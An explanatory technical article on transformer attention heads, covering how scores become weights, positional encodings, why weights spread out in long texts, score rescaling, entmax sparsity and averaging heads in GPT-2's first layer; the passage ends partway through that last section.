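# Attention patterns in transformers: sparse and uniform weights, positional heads and skip-trigram heads

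## How an attention head computes its weights

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token of a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all current language models use some form of it. For every token in a text, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, and these weights sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those tokens and adds the result to the vector that the model keeps for the current token. The full table of weights for all the tokens is the head's attention pattern on that text. Some trained heads put nearly all their weight on a single token and others spread it almost evenly, but they all use the same short calculation.

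### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It is trained to predict the next token. At every position it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text.

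Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the embedding that the model stores for the token's vocabulary entry. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and later work such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts both the name and the view of the model behind it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one number per vocabulary entry, and the model computes its probabilities from them.

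Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward (MLP) layers. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only attention layers move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues first analyze a model with neither kind of layer. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can learn is a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). They then add attention layers but not feed-forward layers, because the parameters of an attention-only transformer multiply out into tables that a person can read. This omits much of a standard transformer, since by their count feed-forward layers hold two thirds of its parameters.

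An attention layer contains several heads, typically twelve in the models of Elhage and colleagues. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as one operation that concatenates the heads' results and multiplies the combined vector by a single output matrix. That matrix can be split into one block per head, which makes the product a sum of separate contributions from each head. No head's weights depend on the other heads in its layer, so it makes sense to study heads one at a time.

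### From query and key to weight

A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ of the token at position $i$ by three matrices of learned parameters:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The first result, the query, describes the kind of token to match from this position. The key is compared with queries from other positions, and the value is what the token passes on to them. All three are much shorter than $x_i$. In the small attention-only models, they usually have 64 numbers each, while $x_i$ has 768.

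To score token $j$ against the query from token $i$, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) and divides by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The divisor keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with 64 entries its typical size is about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that values this large push the next step of the calculation into a region where its gradients almost vanish, so that training can adjust the model's parameters only slightly. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to about 1.

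During training, the model processes a whole text at once, including the tokens it has to predict. A head that could attend to later tokens would copy the next one. The causal mask prevents this by setting token $i$'s score for token $j$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so the first token can attend only to itself, while the thousandth can attend to itself and the 999 tokens before it.

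The softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights depend only on the differences between a query's scores. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token that the mask permits gets a nonzero weight.

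In a text of four tokens, the fourth token's query might have a dot product of 16 with the first token's key and 0 with the other three keys, including its own. If each vector has 64 entries, the dot products are divided by 8, the square root of 64, which gives scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.39, so the first token gets a weight of about 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. Without the division, the first score would be 16, and the other three tokens together would get only about three ten-millionths of the weight.

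A common way to put a number on how concentrated a set of weights is uses the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

In the example, the first token contributes 0.24 to the entropy and the others 0.225 each, for a total of 0.92. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number of positions, is easier to interpret because it is 1 when one token has all the weight and $n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Here it is about 2.5, so by this measure a head that gives 71% of its weight to one of four tokens is closer to averaging two or three tokens than to using only one.

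The sum of the squared weights is a second measure. It equals 1 for a single attended token and $1/n$ for $n$ equally weighted ones. In the example it is 0.53, whose reciprocal is 1.9. The two measures can differ widely on long texts. If one token again has a weight of 0.71, but the remaining 0.29 is spread evenly over a thousand others, the reciprocal of the squared sum is 2.0, hardly different from before, while the effective number of positions rises to about 13.5. This happens because small weights add almost nothing to the squared sum but can add a lot to the entropy. A claim that a head is "sparse" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

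### Where a head attends and what it passes on

Queries and keys affect the result only through their dot product, which means that one can write the calculation without them. Put the vectors of all the tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $x$, and the whole attention pattern is

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

where Elhage and colleagues leave the divisor and the mask unwritten. The other half of the head collapses in the same way. Each value passes through an output matrix $W_O$ on its way back to the residual stream, so what the head adds at position $i$ is

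$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The two formulas share no parameter matrices. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens get weight, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what those tokens contribute to the head's output.

In a first layer, leaving position aside, $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. The QK circuit is the product $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. It has a row and a column for every vocabulary entry and contains the score, before the divisor is applied, for every pair of tokens. The OV circuit is the product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Its entries give the change in each possible next token's logit when the head attends to a given token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but it contains much less independent information because the head reduces each embedding to 64 numbers.

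Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a head's attention pattern and its OV effect can be studied separately, even though the model always runs them together. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. In the second run the softmax has no effect, and the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens. Each token contributes its OV effect times a fixed weight, and the contributions add. If two later tokens give the same earlier token the same weight, the earlier token has the same effect on both predictions.

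Real transformers rescale each vector before a layer processes it (layer normalisation), so the linearity holds only if one also treats those scale factors as fixed. From the second layer on, $x_j$ also contains the output of earlier heads, so the OV circuit of one head can affect the queries and keys of another, and a table of token pairs no longer gives the whole score. Even a token with a large weight, such as 0.7, contributes very little if its value vector is tiny, so Elhage and colleagues often display patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

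### How position enters

The score so far does not depend on a token's position. Without the mask, shuffling the tokens would shuffle the outputs in the same way and change nothing else, as Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. Order matters in language, so most models supply position explicitly.

The original method adds a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding of the token at position $i$. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, learns one such vector per position during training. Vaswani and colleagues instead used sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues use sinusoidal vectors too, but add them only when a head forms its queries and keys. Position can therefore influence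 where a head attends, but the values never contain it.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds no vector. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with a query at position $m$, a key at position $n$ and a rotation of $\theta$ per token, the dot product becomes

$$q_m^T\, R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k_n$$

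where $R$ is the rotation matrix. The two absolute angles have cancelled, and only the distance is left. According to Li, open models of the next-token kind have mostly settled on this method since 2022, the Llama and Qwen3 families among them.

Other models add a number directly to the score for each distance. T5 learns these numbers, while ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, subtracts a fixed amount per token of distance. Relative schemes like these are still in use. Thinking Machines reports that in its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling, learned vectors for each distance performed better than rotary encoding and held up better on longer sequences.

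Some models have no position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models and found them competitive with standard ones across several datasets and sizes. They could also recover a token's approximate position from the internal vectors. They conjectured that the causal mask lets the model work out how many tokens precede each position. A head that spreads its weight evenly could do this. At position $i$ it gives the first token a weight of $1/i$, so if the first token's value has a feature that no other has, the strength of that feature in the average reveals $i$. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) adds that attention in both directions could not recover position this way, because without the mask, shuffling the input tokens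 only shuffles the outputs in the same way.

This kind of signal fades as the text gets longer. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, point out that an even average over the first 1,000 tokens shares 99% of its terms with the average ten positions earlier, so the two are almost indistinguishable. But an average over a sliding window of 64 tokens shares 63 terms with the average one position away, 62 with the average two positions away, and none with those 64 or more positions away, however long the text is. They found the corresponding preference for recent tokens in models of up to 350 million parameters that alternate windowed layers with global ones. The preference grew stronger during training. In most of these models the windowed layers still used rotary encoding, though the effect also appeared without it.

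That result is relevant to some very large models. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Kimi K3 as the first frontier-level model to leave out position encoding everywhere. Its global layers alternate with recurrent layers, in which older tokens gradually fade, and Li credits the recurrent layers with providing information about token order.

### Four terms in the score, two factors in the weight

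When a model adds position vectors to its embeddings, the score splits exactly. Write $t_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, so that $x_i = t_i + p_i$, and $M$ for $W_Q^T W_K / \sqrt{d}$. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = t_i^T M t_j + t_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M t_j + p_i^T M p_j$$

The token-token term scores the match between two tokens regardless of their positions. The token-position term lets the current token direct more weight to certain positions. For example, a full stop might send weight to the start of the text. The position-token term lets the current position direct more weight to certain tokens. The position-position term depends only on the two positions. If it is large for $j = i - 1$ and dominates the other terms, the head will attend to the previous token in any text.

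*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) plots the four terms for a batch of sentences in BERT, a model that reads in both directions and fills in missing words. The two mixed terms looked uniform. To the extent that they were, they had no effect on the weights, because a term that is the same for every $j$ cancels in the softmax. Ke and colleagues then built a version without the mixed terms, and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 82.96 to 84.47. That version also changed how the model treats the special symbol at the start of its input, so dropping the mixed terms may not account for all of the gain. The findings also may not carry over to next-token models, because BERT's training joins sentences from different documents, which by itself weakens any link between a word and its position.

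For a fixed query the four terms pair off according to what they involve on the key's side. Those with $p_j$ add up to a position term $P_{ij} = x_i^T M p_j$, and those with $t_j$ to a content term $E_{ij} = x_i^T M t_j$. The softmax exponentiates their sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Define

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{P_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{P_{ik}}}, \qquad c_{ij} = e^{E_{ij}}$$

and the weight becomes

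$$A_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{k \le i} \pi_{ik}\, c_{ik}}$$

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) uses this decomposition for the first layer of GPT-2 small and calls $\pi$ the positional kernel. This kernel gives the weights the head would assign if every token were the same, since equal content factors cancel.

The earlier example fits the rule with a flat kernel of 0.25 at each position and content factors of 7.39, 1, 1 and 1. If the kernel instead favours recent tokens, with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the products are 0.74, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.45, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.37. The matching token still has the largest weight, but the current token is close behind because of its position alone. If the kernel value at the first position were 0.001, the matching token would get less than 1% of the weight.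 Because the factors multiply, a token needs a reasonable value for both to get much attention.

In GPT-2 the rule is only approximate, because layer normalisation divides each token's vector by a length that depends jointly on the token and its position. To work around this, Gibson computes the content part of every key as if its token were at the query's position. Across 100 web texts, for the six heads in the study, this approximation typically moved about 5% of the total weight to other positions. The kernels depended only weakly on the current token, so it is reasonable to speak of a single kernel for each head.

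In models that add a number to the score for each distance, the position factor is the exponential of that number. Under ALiBi, this factor shrinks by a constant ratio with each token of distance. With rotary encoding, the weight doesn't split into separate content and position factors, because the effect of the rotation depends on the content of the query and key. A kernel for a rotary head can still be found by running the head on a text of identical tokens, but a different token may give a different kernel.

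## What decides whether the weights are sparse or even

A head's weights depend only on the differences between scores, so whether they are sparse or even depends on how far the highest score is above the rest, how many tokens share that score, and how many other tokens there are.

In the simplest case, one token's score exceeds the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens by a gap $g$, and those others are all equal. Subtracting their common score from every score leaves the leader with an exponential of $e^g$ and each rival with an exponential of 1. The leader's weight is then

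$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

Among 1,000 tokens, a gap of 6.9 gives the leader half the weight and a gap of 9.1 gives it 90%. Solving for the gap separates the effect of length from the effect of the weight one wants:

$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens adds about 2.3 to the gap needed between the top score and the others to keep the top-scoring token's weight the same. Raising that weight from 50% to 90% takes another 2.2 at any length. With a gap of 9.1, the top-scoring token gets 90% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 8% among 100,000.

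These are large gaps. When queries and keys have 64 numbers each, a gap of 6.9 is a difference of 55 between dot products, about seven times the typical size of a random dot product. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the entropy of the weights would be close to $\ln n - 1/2$, and a head attending to 1,000 tokens would have about 607 effective positions. A head produces such near-even weights before it has learned to match anything. If one token scores higher than the rest and the others all score equally, a gap of 6.9 reduces the effective number to 63, and a gap of 9.1 reduces it to 2.8.

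Ties limit how much weight a single token can get. If $k$ tokens tie for the highest score, each gets $e^g/(k e^g + n - k)$, which never exceeds $1/k$ however large the gap $g$ is. When all $n$ tokens tie, each gets $1/n$ and the head averages. The head also nearly averages when the scores differ only slightly. Among 1,000 tokens, a gap of 1 raises a token's weight only from 0.10% to 0.27%.

### Rivals at different distances

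In real text the rivals are rarely equal, and a few close ones can matter more than hundreds far behind. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, deal with this by counting. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens, including the leader, whose scores lie within $t$ of the top score. If there is no tie for the lead, define

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

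Hayase and Karakida multiply every score by a factor $\beta$ and prove that, as texts get longer, the weights concentrate on the top token if $\beta$ grows faster than $\Lambda$. If $\beta$ grows more slowly, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. When the other tokens all score $g$ below the top token, $N$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at the gap $g$, so $\Lambda$ is $\ln n / g$. The top token then stands out once $\beta g$ exceeds $\ln n$, which agrees with the gap formula.

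Suppose instead that nine rivals trail the leader by 1 and another 990 trail it by 6. The nine close rivals give $\ln 10 / 1 = 2.3$ and the full thousand give $\ln 1000 / 6 = 1.15$, so the close rivals determine $\Lambda$. Without rescaling, the leader gets 15% of the weight and the top ten tokens together get 64%. Multiplying every score by 2.3 raises the leader's share to just over half.

### Saturation

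If a token's score is $g$ below the top score, its weight relative to the top token's is $e^{-g}$. Multiplying all scores by a constant $c$ changes this ratio to $e^{-cg}$. As $c$ grows, the ratio goes to zero for every token below the top score, however small the gap, while tied tokens keep equal weights. In the limit, called saturation, all the weight goes to the single top token or is split equally among the tokens tied for the top. A saturated head can therefore select one token or average over all of them. Setting $W_Q$ to zero is an easy way to build an averaging head, because every score is then zero for any $c$.

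Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, gave a reason to expect that training moves models towards this limit. They examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The parameter norm, which is the length of the vector containing all the parameters, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the vector's direction stabilised. The norm also grew in smaller language models, with 38 million parameters. Scores are especially sensitive to this growth because doubling both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ quadruples every score for the same input vectors.

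Merrill and colleagues proved that a network whose parameters all keep growing at the same rate approaches its saturated version. To see how close existing models had come, they multiplied all parameters by 1,000 and compared the new internal vectors with the originals. The cosine similarity in the last layer was 1.00 for the small language models, at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa.

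They then counted how many positions each head attended to in saturated versions of the small models, averaging over 200 sentences. The heads formed two clusters, one at about 1 position and the other at about 41. The causal mask left about 41 positions visible on average, so the heads in the second cluster average over all visible positions. The better of the two models also had a few heads in between.

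The count is good evidence that ordinary training can produce both types of head, but it exaggerates how cleanly they separate, because multiplying the parameters pushes every head towards one extreme or the other. A head with almost equal scores averages in the original model, but multiplying the parameters by a large enough constant makes it select one token. This can happen to individual heads even when the internal vectors of the original and scaled models are similar overall.

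### Entropies in larger models

Exact ties for the top score occur in larger models. Hayase and Karakida found them for 6.8% to 8.8% of queries in Qwen-7B-Chat, counting each head's query separately, and for 2.8% to 6.0% in a GPT model with 124 million parameters. If attention fully saturated, more than 90% of queries would therefore put all their weight on a single token, even if their weights are now nearly even.

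Some heads have consistently high or low attention entropy across tasks. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) examined Qwen3-0.6B on 11 tasks and found four heads with entropy above 0.5 on every task and three with entropy below 0.06 on every task. The low-entropy heads put most of their weight on a narrow band of nearby tokens. The high-entropy heads attended selectively to tokens relevant to the reasoning, so high entropy here does not mean that a head averages over the whole text.

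In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays below 0.00001, and "dynamic" heads, whose entropy fluctuates along the text, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so a label based on one small sample may not hold for other texts.

Xu and colleagues applied the threshold to a compressed attention pattern, which pools the queries and keys of whole segments. With only two tokens to attend to, an entropy of 0.00001 requires a gap of about 14 between their scores, and more tokens require a larger gap. Measurements in Google's Gemma models (below) suggest that few heads have gaps that large between individual tokens, so "rigid" probably describes concentration on one segment more often than on one token.

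### Why weights spread out in longer texts

A trained head's parameters are fixed, but the number of tokens varies from text to text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight becomes small once there are enough tokens.

Suppose that all scores lie between $m$ and $M$ at every length, and call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the spread. The exponential of any one score is at most $e^M$, and the sum of all $n$ exponentials is at least $n e^m$. Dividing gives an upper bound of $e^\delta / n$ on any weight. Taking the smallest possible numerator and the largest possible sum gives the matching lower bound, so

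$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; A_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Both bounds fall as $1/n$, so every weight must too. The gap formula gives the exact maximum weight, which a token reaches when its score is $M$ and every other score is $m$.

Veličković and colleagues conclude that the assumption of bounded scores holds for every head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous feed-forward layers, and that the bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, continuous feed-forward layers turn bounded sets of vectors into bounded sets, and attention takes weighted averages of values, which stay within the same bounds as the values. For any chosen weight $\epsilon$, all the head's weights are therefore below it once $n$ exceeds $e^\delta/\epsilon$.

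The proof does not cover some designs. Under ALiBi, the scores have no lower bound and the sum of the position factors stays bounded however long the text is, so recent tokens can keep a substantial weight. A sliding window also avoids the problem by limiting $n$ to the window's width.

To see dispersion in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. With 16 items, the head concentrated its weight on the largest one, and the model was right 98.6% of the time. As the sets grew, the weights became more even, and accuracy fell to 89.7% with 128 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

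The lemma accounts only for the part of the decline caused by having more items. The items always came from the same distribution, so a bigger set also contains more items close to the largest one. As the set grows, the gap between the largest item and the next largest shrinks, and sometimes the wrong item gets the top score.

#### How large the spread can get

A spread has to come from the parameters. A dot product cannot exceed the product of its two vectors' lengths, and a matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, written $\sigma$. Before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, this gives

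$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma(W_Q)\,\sigma(W_K)\,\|x_i\| \max_j \|x_j\|$$

Layer normalisation limits the lengths of the token vectors, so a head needs large enough query and key matrices to produce a large spread of scores. An averaging head does not need large matrices. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the spread, so large matrices can still produce nearly equal scores.

In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026) relate the size of these scores to how many tokens a model needs. They replaced full attention in a document classifier with attention to a random sample of keys for each query. A quarter of the keys recovered most of the accuracy. The model needed more keys to match its original output when the largest attainable scores were higher. We would expect this if random sampling preserves an average well but often misses the one token that a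 sparse head needs.

Veličković and colleagues also measured actual spreads by running two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Combining these spreads with the gap formula gives the limits in the table below. The last column is the length beyond which no single token could get half the weight.

| Model and head | Spread | Most weight on one of 4,000 tokens | Longest text with half on one token |
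|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, smallest | 2.28 | 0.24% | 10 tokens |
| Gemma 2B, mean | 5.69 | 6.9% | about 300 tokens |
| Gemma 2B, largest | 14.78 | 99.8% | about 2.6 million tokens |
| Gemma 7B, smallest | 0.09 | 0.03% | 2 tokens |
| Gemma 7B, mean | 5.82 | 7.8% | about 340 tokens |
| Gemma 7B, largest | 32.74 | over 99.9% | over 100 trillion tokens |

At 4,000 tokens, a head with Gemma 2B's mean spread can give one token at most about 7% of the weight, though ten tokens tied at the top could together get 43%. The standard deviation of the spread across heads is 2.05, and a head two standard deviations above the mean could give a single token 82%. So at this length, only heads with unusually large spreads can attend sparsely to one token.

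The 7B head with a spread of 0.09 is at the other extreme. None of its weights can differ from an even share by more than about 9%, whatever the order of its scores.

These are maximum values, since in practice not every rival has the lowest score, and they come from one code file. Still, they show that trained models can remain far from saturation. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons. Noise in the training data discourages extreme parameters, and separating the scores further helps training little once the weights are sharp. The gap formula illustrates the second reason, because the leader's weight grows with the gap at a rate of $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 50% and only about 0.01 when it is 99%.

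Once a head's gap is large enough for the text lengths used in training, further training may therefore do little to widen it. The same gap is too small for much longer texts. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of longer and longer sequences, the entropy of the heads in its first layer rose.

### Rescaling the scores

Dividing the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, can counter dispersion. This widens the gaps between them and lowers the entropy, unless all the scores are equal. A temperature of zero would give the saturated head. But if the wrong token has the highest score, lowering the temperature gives it more weight and the right token less.

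Veličković and colleagues instead set the temperature according to the entropy of the weights. Their method computes the ordinary weights, uses a fitted curve to convert their entropy into a temperature of at most 1, and then recomputes the weights at that temperature. To fit the curve, they took cases in which the largest item did not have the top score and found the temperature that maximized that item's weight.

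This raised accuracy at finding the largest item from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains were consistent over ten training runs but recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Applying the curve to an already trained Gemma 2B did not work well on algorithmic problems, where one number often spans several tokens and a head must attend to all of them. Using the method during fine-tuning as well improved the model's results on nearly all of 30 algorithms.

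Another approach ties the scale directly to length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. With equal rivals, the leader's weight becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sg}}$$

In a long text, the second term in the denominator is close to $n^{1-sg}$. If $g$ is greater than $1/s$, this term goes to zero as the text grows, and the highest-scoring token's weight approaches 1. If all the scores lie within less than $1/s$ of one another, every weight still goes to zero. The threshold $1/s$ doesn't depend on the length of the text. With $s = 0.43$, it is about 2.3, and a token with a gap of 5 among 1,000 tokens gets more than 99.9% of the weight, compared with 13% under the ordinary softmax. This does not contradict the dispersion lemma, because the rescaled scores are no longer bounded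 as $n$ grows.

Nakanishi tested the method in models with 162 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Each model had to retrieve a seven-digit number hidden earlier in a long text. The model with rescaled scores found the number fairly reliably in texts about ten times the training length, where the standard model failed. At 8,000 tokens, the standard model's heads put hardly any weight on the number.

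The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, though. Before testing, Nakanishi multiplied a constant in the rotary position encoding by 50 without retraining, which made the standard model worse even on short texts. Switching to the new scaling after ordinary training helped much less than using it from the start.

Later experiments support the basic idea. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared three versions of the same model on a similar retrieval test. Increasing all scores by a constant factor helped on long texts, and increasing them with the logarithm of position helped more. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that Nakanishi's scaling improved retrieval under almost every position encoding it tried, but the choice of encoding still mattered.

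#### Is the logarithm the right scale?

Theory also supports the logarithm. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a factor proportional to $\ln n$ marks the boundary between two kinds of failure. All the token vectors collapse to a single direction if the factor is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large. The gap formula leads to the same scale, because rivals at a constant distance receive little of the total weight only when $\beta g$ grows at least as fast as $\ln n$.

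Other assumptions about the competing scores lead to other scales. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) assumes normally distributed scores and derives a scale that grows as the square root of the logarithm. The gap between the highest of $n$ normal draws and the bulk itself grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, which supplies part of the separation needed. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) attributes the disagreement among such laws to the geometry of the competing scores, a view that fits Hayase and Karakida's count of competing scores.

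Hayase and Karakida tested this on two models by letting the factor grow as $(\ln n)^\xi$ and looking for the best exponent $\xi$. On texts longer than its training length, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with an exponent of 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. In the GPT model with 124 million parameters, which learned a separate factor for each length, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.46. The exponents they predicted by counting rivals, using only the scores, were about 2.3 and 1.75 for Qwen and 0.52 to 0.69 for GPT. These don't match the measured exponents exactly, but both sets are above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for GPT.

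The GPT experiment repeats one that Nakanishi used to justify the logarithm. The difference between the two fitted exponents overstates the disagreement, because Nakanishi allowed an added constant and Hayase and Karakida did not. Either formula can fit a slowly rising curve over 1,024 positions. The stronger evidence against a universal $\ln n$ is that the required rate varies between models and between heads within a model.

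### Exact zeros

Entmax is a family of functions that, unlike the softmax, can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For a parameter $\alpha$ above 1, the weight of a token with score $s_i$ is

$$A_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function turns into the softmax. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the weights sparser.

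The formula implies that a token gets all the weight once its score exceeds every other score by $1/(\alpha-1)$, regardless of how many other tokens there are. This gap is 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1 for $\alpha = 2$. If one token among 4,000 scores 2 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it only 0.18% of the weight. Entmax can still average, since it gives every token $1/n$ when all the scores are equal.

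In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) used this family to let each head in a translation model learn its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, so that its sparsity was set during training. In the part of the model that reads the source sentence, the learned values formed two groups, one near 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. In the part that writes the translation, which cannot look ahead, like a next-token model, the values formed a single group and attention was generally denser. The researchers suspect that a head with fewer tokens available loses too much if it gives many of them no weight.

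Learning $\alpha$ did not reduce translation quality. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 26.02 to 26.93 on English to German, and the gains on the three other language pairs were at most 0.2 points. The models trained at 75% of the speed of the softmax version. The experiment shows that a mix of sparse and dense heads can emerge without being imposed, although the clearest split was in a part of the model without a causal mask.

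Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that entmax's exact zeros can prevent dispersion in long texts if the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows slowly enough. The proof does not guarantee this slow growth. A fixed $\alpha$ can also discard too many tokens, because the range of scores tends to widen as a text gets longer. They therefore added a scaling factor that depends on length and on the current token, with parameters that each head learns.

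The comparison used small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens and language models with 420 million parameters trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the recall task, the model must return the values that belong to given keys, and in the reversal task it must output a sequence in reverse order. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Method | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Reversal, 256 tokens | Perplexity on ArXiv papers, 16K tokens | Retrieval of a hidden item, 16K tokens |
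|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.0% | 12.71 | 0.8% |
| Softmax scaled with log length | 26.7% | 0.0% | 12.31 | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 9.3% | 28.5% | 10.07 | 1.2% |
| Entmax with learned scale | 95.3% | 96.4% | 10.01 | 97.4% |

Exact zeros account for nearly all of the improvement in perplexity but almost none of the improvement in retrieving a hidden item, where rescaling with length helps far more. On recall at 16,384 tokens, plain entmax scored 66.8%, compared with 80.2% for the softmax. Combining exact zeros with rescaling gave the best results in all four columns, but it retrieved only 25.4% of the items on a harder retrieval test at 8,000 tokens, and no method could sort sequences eight times the training length.

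Entmax by itself saves little computation, because the head must compute every score before discarding any. In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) instead apply entmax to summaries of blocks of 64 tokens, then use a softmax within the blocks that remain. They adapted existing models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to this method. At 16,000 tokens, the largest model skipped about three quarters of the blocks and averaged 83.6% on the long-text benchmark RULER, against 85.3% with full attention. A method that keeps a fixed number of blocks reached 78.9% at the same sparsity. Entmax kept more blocks in the early layers and fewer in the middle ones.

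## Heads that average over many tokens

A head that spreads its weight evenly over many tokens outputs the mean of their contributions, which can measure proportions. Suppose one coordinate of each token's contribution is 1 if the token is a French word and 0 otherwise. If 12 of the 300 tokens so far are French, the head adds 0.04 to that coordinate of the current token's vector, regardless of their order. A feed-forward layer can compare this number with a threshold or combine it with other proportions to identify a topic. If the model also has some measure of the text's length, it can calculate the count from the proportion.

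The mean loses the order of the tokens. It also has only as many dimensions as the head's value vectors, so a head with 64-dimensional value vectors can represent at most 64 independent proportions, far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary.

Merrill and colleagues found a cluster of averaging heads when they saturated small language models. The first layer of GPT-2 small contains less extreme averaging heads. Using Gibson's split of each attention weight into a position factor and a content factor, one can work out from the parameters much of what these heads compute.

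### Kernels in the first layer of GPT-2

GPT-2 small has three types of positional kernel (the weights a head would give to identical tokens), according to Gibson's essay *Positional kernels of attention heads* (2025). A local kernel covers roughly the last five tokens, a slowly decaying one fades over about 50, and a near-uniform one covers the whole text. Local and slowly decaying kernels keep their shape as the current position moves along the text.

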